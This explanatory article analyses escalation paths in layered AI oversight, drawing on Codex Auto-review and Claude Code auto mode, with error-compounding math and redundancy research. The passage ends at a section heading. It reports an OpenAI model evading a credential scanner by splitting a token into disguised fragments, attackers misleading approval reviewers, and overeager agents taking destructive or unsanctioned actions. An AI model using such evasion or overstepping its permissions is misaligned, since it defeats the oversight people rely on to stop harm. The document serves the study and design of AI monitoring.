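# Escalation paths in layered AI oversight: is the final arbiter the weakest link?

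## What an escalation path is and how current AI systems use one

AI systems that write code, screen online posts or read medical scans make far more decisions than people could check one by one, so organisations that deploy them often oversee them in layers. A simple first layer, such as a fixed rule or a small classifier, settles routine decisions and sends doubtful or disputed ones to a stronger model or a person. An escalation path is the route a case takes from the layer that first handled it to a reviewer with more authority. A case is the action, output or decision under review, and a reviewer is any model or person that judges a case, at any layer.

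*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. It lists escalating a decision as one way to intervene, alongside correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and retraining the system. It also distinguishes real-time oversight from oversight of the system as a whole. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing the first, while a developer who watches for slow drift across many reports and retrains the model is doing the second. Escalation mostly serves real-time oversight by getting a better judgement on a single case, ideally before that case does harm.

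### The parts of an escalation path

OpenAI built a system to monitor its own models during training, and that system has all the parts of an escalation path. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it works.

The first layer checks every case and settles most of them. OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity, on every token (word or word fragment) the model produces. A layer that runs on everything has to use little computing power, yet OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system still uses roughly 20% as much as the computation it monitors. Any reviewer can allow a harmful case (a miss, or false negative) or flag or block a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive).

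A trigger is the rule or event that sends a case up. It can be a classifier's score, a fixed rule such as "any request to reach the internet", or a reviewer's own doubt. It can also be an objection from the party a decision affects, which makes the escalation an appeal. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that go up. Even a perfect reviewer at the top cannot catch a harmful case that no trigger sends up.

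An escalated case comes with some information about it, and the higher reviewer judges mainly from that. OpenAI's classifiers pass flagged cases to increasingly sophisticated and costly automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. Judging a case from the last command alone would be much harder.

Escalated cases then wait in a queue until a reviewer gets to them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and it pages its safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. When the reviewers are people, there is a risk of approval fatigue, in which a person scrutinizes requests less carefully as they accumulate.

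The final arbiter is the model or person whose ruling no further layer reviews. In OpenAI's path, the paged teams are the final arbiter. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to carry the action out. One common measure of what the top layer contributes is the reversal rate, the share of escalated or appealed decisions that this layer overturns. The rate is hard to interpret alone, because a low one could mean that the lower layer judges well, that the arbiter defers to it, or that the two have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases.

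An escalation path also needs a default for cases awaiting a decision, which may be to block, allow or pause them. In OpenAI's path, the activity can continue while the teams investigate the alert, but OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. On these targets, about an hour could pass between the first flag and the pause. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a stricter "fail-closed" default, under which an action does not proceed until every applicable control has explicitly allowed it.

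Finally, the lower layers receive the ruling and carry it out. A ruling can also affect later cases. For example, an operator who sees the same harmless request escalated every day can change the trigger to stop escalating it.

### Second opinions, audits and emergency stops

Three other safeguards resemble escalation but work differently. One is a second opinion on every case, which needs no trigger. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) explains how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses second opinions and then escalation. AI reviewers provide the second opinions by searching every proposed code change for bugs, and a separate pass checks its security. These reviews use compute on every change. A classifier then handles escalation by deciding whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change,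 though some parts of the code always require a person. This step saves human time only to the extent that the classifier correctly identifies changes that don't need a person's approval.

A random audit checks a random sample of cases, usually after the fact. It does nothing for most individual cases, but it lets reviewers estimate how many harmful ones the first layer missed. An escalation path cannot provide that estimate, because the cases that reach the top are not a random sample.

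An emergency stop halts an activity without settling whether it was acceptable. Tallam separates pausing from escalating in a list of six interventions that an agent's control system can use beyond allow and deny: pausing, escalating, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling back an effect that has already happened. The system can pause an agent without asking anyone to judge it, and can escalate one action while the agent continues with others.

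### Auto-review: a worked example

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads code, edits files and runs commands. It does most of this inside a sandbox, a technical boundary that restricts what its commands can access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes this boundary as a set of user-controlled limits on file and network access.

Until April 2026, Codex users had two choices. Default mode stopped for human approval whenever the agent needed to go outside the sandbox, and Full Access mode removed the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that the constant stopping made security worse. Some users switched to Full Access. Others wrote exceptions so broad that they defeated the purpose of requiring approval. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". Others approved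 commands they did not fully understand. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a second AI agent make the approval decisions instead of the user. Anthropic offers a comparable auto mode for Claude Code.

The agent doing the work is the one that asks. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product documentation, the triggers include:

- commands that need permissions beyond the sandbox
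- network requests that the sandbox or current policy blocks
- edits to files outside the permitted folders
- calls to external tools whose settings require approval
- visits to a new website through the agent's browser

These rules depend only on where an action reaches, not on how dangerous it is or how unsure the agent is about it. A destructive command that stays inside the sandbox therefore doesn't trigger them.

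A separate Codex agent rules on the request and has no other task. At launch, this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning level. It receives the exact action that the main agent proposes and a compact transcript, which typically holds the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks to fill gaps, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, a written security policy and the likely impact, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. One reason to keep the two roles apart, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that training pushes the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

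The action runs if the reviewer approves it. After a denial, Codex returns the reviewer's reasons to the main agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. As an emergency stop, Codex ends the turn (one stretch of work on a user's request) after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in that turn. If the reviewer runs out of time, the agent instead receives a message that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

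The reviewing model is the final arbiter of approvals because an approved action runs without anyone else checking it first, so a mistaken approval gets no second review at this boundary. A mistaken denial can get one from a person, because a user can select the denied action and approve it for one retry. OpenAI sends the retry through Auto-review again, and the reviewer can refuse a second time if the policy bars users from overriding that kind of denial. Companies can set their own policy, which takes precedence over an individual user's.

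Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this process with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. In manual mode, all 720 would have gone to a person. Auto-review therefore cut the share of actions escalated to a person from 7.2% to 0.03%. This is a 240-fold reduction, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI reports overall. The ratios depend on the type of work and how the user sets up the sandbox.

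A reviewer that approved everything would interrupt people even less, so the snapshot cannot show whether Auto-review works well. The same applies to its 99.1% approval rate in OpenAI's usability test, which used real requests that users had themselves approved. Recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches, is more informative. OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall well, so the researchers used existing and synthetic test cases.

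| Test | What counted as a catch | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | The reviewer denies the case | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: planted text that tries to take over the agent | The reviewer denies the case | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | The reviewer would reject at least one action in the whole run | 96.1% |

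The overeagerness result seems the most important for ordinary use because it concerns an agent that does damage while trying to be helpful. Auto-review let through nearly one such case in ten. The prompt-injection figure covers three kinds of attack: running code from outside, stealing secrets and uploading data. Recall drops to 90.2% when the other attack categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering, are added. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, and they often agreed with that judgement. All of these percentages cover only actions that a reviewer examined, so they don't measure harm among the 9,280 actions that stayed in the sandbox.

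Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect a system of this kind to give guarantees. They also warn against treating it as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act within the sandbox and never make a request.

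*Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a code change on 16 April, shortly before the release, replaced the reviewer's general GPT-5.4 label with a dedicated model name, codex-auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues still named GPT-5.4 Thinking two weeks later, so the new label does not show that the model changed. They also found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and discerning what the user intended, which suggests that a reviewer built on a newer model would miss less than the April figures indicate. OpenAI still uses Auto-review for persistent agents, along with sandboxing, separate agent identities and activity logs.

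Since the release, OpenAI has added a layer that can intervene without a request. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that got past a scanner that had blocked it for using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Another path starts with security alerts on employees' computers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes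 an AI triage agent that reads the Codex logs behind an alert and passes its analysis to the security team.

### Why designers escalate at all

The case for escalation comes from economics and predates AI. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asked how a firm should organise knowledge when it is costly to match each problem with somebody who can solve it. His answer was a hierarchy in which production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and specialised problem solvers take the exceptional or harder ones. Economists call the arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, and the practice "management by exception". *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which adds AI agents to Garicano's model, explains that the hierarchy helps by shielding the most knowledgeable people from routine work.

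Suppose that an expert takes a fraction *h* of the time to answer a question that a worker spends on one problem, and that workers get stuck on a share *q* of their problems. One expert can then support 1/(*hq*) workers. If *h* is one tenth and *q* is one fifth, one expert can support 50 workers, and halving *q* raises that to 100. Auto-review reduces *q*. A user who faces 3 questions per 10,000 actions instead of 720 could in principle supervise 240 times as much agent work, if the remaining questions take no longer to answer. They probably do take longer, because auto-review has removed the easy ones.

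AI can also take a middle position in such a hierarchy. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm in which a worker who is stuck turns first to an AI system, which answers every problem up to a certain difficulty and passes the rest to human experts. The firm's best response is to hire workers who know less, because help has become cheap. If the result carries over to oversight, a good upper layer would give designers a reason to spend less on the lower one, and oversight would then depend more on the top.

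The Claude Code team makes the economic argument about its own work. Wang calls human time and attention the scarce resource, and the team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but the process has many layers, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of using risk to decide who must approve a change. The reversal rate also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

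Garicano's argument explains why escalation is efficient, but not whether it is safe. His workers generally know when they can't solve a problem, and they want help. An AI agent about to delete the wrong database may not know that anything is wrong, and an agent or user who wants to get past a control has a reason not to ask. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) draws a similar distinction within economics, between hierarchies that refer hard problems upward and hierarchies in which higher-level agents report on lower-level ones and so influence their pay. Like AI oversight, the second kind has to deal with incentives.

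The top layer also doesn't always know more than the layers below it. Auto-review's authority comes from its separate role, and its model may be no more capable than the agent it reviews. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would work in the harder case where the judge is less capable than the AI system it supervises, such as having two models debate in front of the judge.

### Three charges against escalation

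These differences from Garicano's firm lead to three objections to escalation. One is that it concentrates risk. Auto-review decides every boundary request with the same model and, within an organisation, often the same policy, so an attacker who finds a way to mislead the reviewer may be able to reuse that method wherever the same reviewer is used. This objection is serious if the reviewer's errors are systematic, but much less so if they are scattered and another layer catches them.

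Escalation also invites strategic behaviour. People and AI agents can learn what triggers a review and stay just below the threshold, phrase a request so that it passes, or raise disputes because a delay or a second ruling might favour them. The users who exempted every "python" command were avoiding a nuisance, but they still weakened the boundary.

The remaining objection is that escalation overloads reviewers, especially human ones. Reviewers who receive too many cases approve them hurriedly, but a person who receives very few may be left with rare, difficult cases and little practice at judging them. Auto-review has greatly reduced the risk of overload, and the user now sees 3 actions in 10,000, but its published figures do not measure whether the user judges those actions well.

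## How errors combine from the first flag to the final ruling

An escalation path stops a harmful case only if three steps all succeed. A lower layer has to flag the case, the flag has to reach the final arbiter before the harm happens, and the arbiter has to uphold it. Write *f* for the share of harmful cases that the lower layer flags, *r* for the share of those flags that arrive in time, and *u* for the share of the timely flags that the arbiter upholds. The chance of stopping a harmful case is the product:

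P(stop) = *f* × *r* × *u*

Suppose the first layer flags 95% of harmful cases, 90% of those flags reach the arbiter in time, and the arbiter upholds 80% of those. The path then stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68% of harmful cases. Nearly a third get through, even though no single step loses more than 20% of the cases that reach it.

This defines the weakest link as the step with the smallest factor. Raising one factor by a percentage point raises the product by a percentage point times the other two factors, so the gain is largest at the smallest factor. The gains differ more between steps if an improvement instead halves a step's failures.

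| Step improved | Starting value | Cases stopped after adding 5 points | Cases stopped after halving the step's failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging | 95% | 72.0% | 70.2% |
| Arriving in time | 90% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Upholding | 80% | 72.7% | 77.0% |

This path can't stop a larger share of harmful cases than its smallest factor, so even with perfect flagging and no delay it would stop only 80% of them. The formula also leaves out costs. The gains from five-point improvements in the table differ by less than one point, so a designer who can improve flagging at half the price should probably do that first.

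The factors depend on the path's design. A path that holds every flagged action until the arbiter rules has *r* = 1. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models can let activity continue for about an hour, so its *r* is below 1 for harms that take minutes.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, illustrates the formula. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it examined, and the whole system missed 81.0% of all dangerous ones.

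Those figures correspond to catch rates of 29.7% for the dangerous actions that reached the classifier and 19.0% for all dangerous actions, which implies that about 64% reached it (0.64 × 0.297 = 0.19). Sending it every action would have raised the overall catch rate to about 30%, if it judged the extra actions equally well. A perfect classifier receiving the same actions would have raised it to about 64%. Ji and colleagues emphasise the dangerous actions that never reached the classifier, but on their numbers the classifier, as final arbiter, was the weaker link. They deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary use.

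The formula also shows that flagging an action doesn't guarantee it will be stopped. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of fixed rules and four AI judges on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. A judge could allow an action, block it, or answer "review", which refers it to a person. One judge's miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. Counting referrals as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most. Counting them this way also assumes that *r* and *u* are both 1.

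### Must every layer agree to block, or can any layer do it?

In the path above, stopping a case requires both the lower layer and the arbiter. A designer could instead let either one stop it alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed the same choice for organisations whose members make mistakes when selecting projects. In their hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one firm rejects can go to another.

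If each evaluator approves a given project with probability *p*, and the evaluators err independently, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*) for both good and bad projects, so it accepts more bad projects and rejects fewer good ones.

In oversight, each action corresponds to a project. If any layer can block, every action needs approval from all of them, as in a hierarchy. If blocking requires every layer to agree, one approval is enough, as in a polyarchy. An escalation path is therefore a polyarchy in this sense when the arbiter can approve an action that the first layer flagged, even if the path looks like a hierarchy on an organisation chart.

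Suppose two layers each miss a share *m* of harmful actions and raise false alarms on a share *a* of harmless ones, again with independent errors. If both must agree to block an action, a harmful one escapes when either layer misses it, and a harmless one is blocked only when both raise a false alarm. If either layer can block alone, a harmful action escapes only when both miss it, and a harmless one is blocked when either raises a false alarm.

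| Design | Misses | False alarms | Example with *m* = 10% and *a* = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | *m* | *a* | 10% missed, 5% false alarms |
| Both must agree to block | 1 − (1 − *m*)² | *a*² | 19% missed, 0.25% false alarms |
| Either can block | *m*² | 1 − (1 − *a*)² | 1% missed, 9.75% false alarms |

Adding layers raises the overall miss rate if all of them must agree, and lowers it if any one of them can raise the alarm. If three such layers must agree, they miss 27% of harmful actions. For designs in which any layer can raise the alarm, *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of all the layers, under the stated assumption that they are independent.

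Which design is better depends on what should happen when the layers disagree, since they give the same result whenever the layers agree. Sah and Stiglitz put this in terms of projects with mixed reviews: accept them if their expected profit is positive. For oversight, let π be the share of actions that are harmful, *L* the cost of letting a harmful action through and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking on a split verdict pays if

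π × *L* × *m*(1 − *m*) > (1 − π) × *C* × *a*(1 − *a*)

With the error rates in the table and one harmful action in 1,000, the condition holds if a miss is more than about 530 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible if the missed action deletes a production database, but much less plausible if it gives a file a bad name.

*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their analysis to an intermediate design, committees that require a chosen level of consensus. If two out of three layers must agree to block an action, the error rates above give 2.8% misses and 0.7% false alarms, both better than a single layer. An escalation path can get the same result without three reviews of every action if two reviewers judge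 each one and a third rules only when they disagree. They would disagree on 18% of harmful actions and 9.5% of harmless ones. These figures all assume independent errors.

### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of the system as it stood in March 2026, so readers can see what the upper layer contributed. File reads and other actions that cannot change anything run automatically, as do edits inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time.

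The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if this stage allows it. If it flags the action, the second stage judges the same material, reasoning step by step before it decides. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results mainly because they may contain planted instructions.

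The action waits for the verdict, so *r* is 1. Both stages must agree to block, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed. This is a good reason to make the first stage strict. Sah and Stiglitz similarly derived that evaluators in a polyarchy set a higher bar for approval than those in a hierarchy, partly because nobody will recheck what they approve.

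| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | Share of first-stage flags overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On the real overeager actions, the first stage caught 93.4% and the full system caught 83%, so the second stage upheld 83/93.4, or 89%, of the correct flags and overturned the other 11%. On the synthetic attempts, it upheld 94.3/98.2, or 96%, and overturned 4%. The second stage discriminates well, since it overturned 95% of the false alarms but only 4% to 11% of the correct flags. It is still the weaker stage on both sets of dangerous actions, with 89% against the first stage's 93% on the real ones and 96%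 against 98% on the synthetic ones.

The figures for real actions are based on only 52 examples. The 17% miss rate represents about 9 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The gap between the two stages is only five or six actions. Anthropic collected the examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is much larger but covers only one kind of harm.

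In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it sometimes treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

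Anthropic accepts the higher miss rate partly because some users had turned off permission prompts altogether. For them, auto mode is a large improvement even though it misses 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step back for users who carefully read every request, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

False alarms can also interrupt the user. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to just one retry. But auto mode stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Without the second stage, the false-alarm rate would be 8.5%, and about 235 harmless actions would be enough to produce 20 blocks, so long sessions would repeatedly require the user's attention, which auto mode was supposed to avoid. With the second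 stage, the rate is 0.4%, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks.

### What a flag means when danger is rare

To judge how likely a flagged action is to be dangerous, an arbiter needs to know the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, as well as the error rates. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, then 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At the March error rates for overeager actions, the first stage flags about 93 of the dangerous actions and 8,492 of the harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged actions are dangerous. After the second stage, 83 dangerous and 400 harmless actions remain blocked, so about 17% of the blocked actions are dangerous.

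| Dangerous actions | First-stage flags that are real | Final blocks that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare enough. If 1 in 1,000 cases is dangerous, for example, 99% of first-stage flags can be false alarms. An arbiter who overturned every flag without reading it would then be right 99% of the time but would dismiss every real danger that was flagged. A perfect arbiter would also overturn 99% of the flags, so the reversal rate barely distinguishes the two.

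At the same base rate, the second stage prevents about 8,090 false alarms per 100,000 actions and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, or roughly 780 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If each false alarm leads to a ten-second retry, 780 of them take a little over two hours. Many overeager actions do less damage than a two-hour delay, but a leaked credential or a deleted database can do far more. The second stage therefore looks like a poor trade for the most severe actions if false alarms cause nothing worse than retries.

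They probably aren't. Codex users who got too many approval requests switched to Full Access or wrote very broad exceptions. If users reacted similarly to auto mode, the classifier would never examine their actions. The ratio also rises to about 7,800 to one if danger is ten times rarer than assumed here.

A designer can set a different rule for each kind of harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", a category that includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is never supposed to approve these actions, so a vague sign of consent should no longer be enough to get one approved. A user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

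Auto mode has also improved since March. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate with these figures, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from blocking more actions.

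### Why layers rarely fail independently

Multiplying error rates can make a stack of mediocre safeguards look very reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If ten such techniques fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they all fail on the same cases, the chance is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

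Complete overlap in errors also removes the difference between letting either layer block an action and requiring both to agree. Suppose the two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones always err on the same actions. Under either rule, the pair still misses 10% and raises false alarms on 5%, but it takes up to twice the work of one layer.

Layers can make the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone, or because the layers rely on the same information. Auto mode's two stages share a model and nearly all of their input, so a fact that appears only in a tool's output is missing from both. AI judges also tend to make correlated errors. Two of the judges that Yang tested both missed the same 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

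With people there is a further problem, because the presence of one layer can change how another behaves. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 and warned that it could make the sites less secure. He described three ways for redundancy to backfire:

- A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats all the components. An extra aircraft engine makes it less likely that every engine stops, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and bring down the plane. An extra guard could turn out to be working for the attackers.
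- Social shirking happens when people take less care because they expect somebody else to do the job.
- Overcompensation happens when people feel safer and take larger risks.

Shirking bears most directly on escalation. A first reviewer may pass a case without checking it carefully because the arbiter will look at it, while the arbiter assumes the first reviewer has already done the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that something similar happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. The crash shows that many reviewers can miss the same fault, but not that having so many reviewers caused them to miss it.

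The 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by American F-15 fighters is a closer fit. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him so, which left the lead pilot without a second opinion. Air Force investigators also blamed unclear guidance and mistakes by the crew of a radar plane, according to a later summary by the GAO, the congressional audit office.

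The effect of shirking depends on how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, varies the numbers in Sagan's illustration. In the original, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each added guard leaves the others with 85%, or in a milder version 95%, of their previous effectiveness. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

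| Effect of each added guard | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 4 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every version, even the most pessimistic. The effect of adding more guards depends almost entirely on an assumption for which, as Bunn pointed out, there was no public data. He also noted advantages of a larger force, which may be more willing to stand and fight and has enough people to require two of them for any critical task.

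Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common-mode errors made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made that fall worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire alone, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but the strength it gives each mechanism is also an assumption. Bunn suggested measuring these strengths in mock attacks, while allowing for the fact that guards who know about a test may shirk less. The equivalent for an escalation path would be to plant known harmful cases and compare how reviewers perform with and without another layer behind them.

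When a layer is added above a classifier, the people who tune the classifier can become less careful, by loosening its threshold or no longer investigating its misses. A person who reviews its output can also become less careful, though a fixed classifier won't change. The damage depends on whether either reviewer can block a case alone or both must agree. Suppose two reviewers would each miss 10% of harmful cases when working alone, and their errors are independent. If either can block, both would have to relax until each missed about 32% before the pair did worse than one careful reviewer. If both must agree, the pair misses 19% from the start, and 37% if one of them relaxes enough to miss 30%. An escalation path whose arbiter can overturn flags requires both to agree, so it misses more than one careful reviewer would even before anyone relaxes.

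## What sends a case upward, and what never becomes a dispute

The share of harmful cases that a lower layer flags, *f* in the formula above, depends on what triggers escalation. Auto-review uses fixed rules about where an action reaches. Other systems escalate a case when the first reviewer is unsure, when two reviewers disagree, or when the possible harm is severe. These triggers work automatically, so they don't depend on an affected person appealing or an agent asking for help, which it may fail to do. But each trigger misses some harmful cases, and those go ahead without anyone objecting.

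### Low confidence and Chow's rule

The classic rule for acting on doubt comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition: hand a case over when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $20. A first reviewer that is 70% sure has a 30% chance of losing $20, an expected loss of $6, so it should escalate. At 90% the expected loss is only $2, so it should decide alone. The break-even point is 75%, and in general it is

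threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold does as well if the reviewer's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it gets 75% of cases right when it reports 75% confidence. Small errors in confidence matter only near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a reviewer with a threshold of 80% makes the same decision whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

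Chow's rule gives every review the same fixed cost, so it ignores differences in how likely the higher reviewer is to be wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a cascade, in which one model can pass a case to a second, more expensive one. The first should pass it on only if

(second model's chance of being right) − (first model's chance of being right) > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

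In the example, the right-hand side is 25%. If the first reviewer has a 60% chance of being right and the second has 65%, Chow's rule escalates the case because 60% is below the 75% threshold. But the second opinion costs $5 and reduces the expected loss by only $1.

The first reviewer's confidence alone is still a good trigger if the second reviewer is about equally accurate on every case. It works badly if the second reviewer is a specialist, because the first reviewer's doubt doesn't show which cases the specialist is good at. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models. A small model was just as uncertain about questions that a larger model could answer as about questions that neither could answer. The larger model answered only 36 of 100 test questions correctly, and the small model's uncertainty was little better than chance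 at identifying which questions were worth escalating.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for AI agents. They replayed agents' attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, up to a chosen moment, then tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because the cases were still ranked in the same order.

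They then trained a controller on what happened after each option, including a handover, instead of on the risk of failure alone. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over, the new controller handed over 35% of tasks instead of 48%, and 45% of tasks succeeded instead of 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was a second attempt by the same model. In oversight, quitting corresponds to blocking an action without escalating it, which a first layer that can only allow or escalate can't do.

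A trigger that favours cases where review helps most can also leave the worst cases unreviewed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer with time to check 144. One ranking used only the risk of error, and another also used severity and how easy the error would be to correct. Both selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the second included about 102 errors with a clear correction, compared with 43 for the first. It also left more severe errors unreviewed. That trade is reasonable when the aim is to correct answers, but less so for dangerous actions, because a reviewer can block an action without knowing how to fix it.

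### Learning to defer

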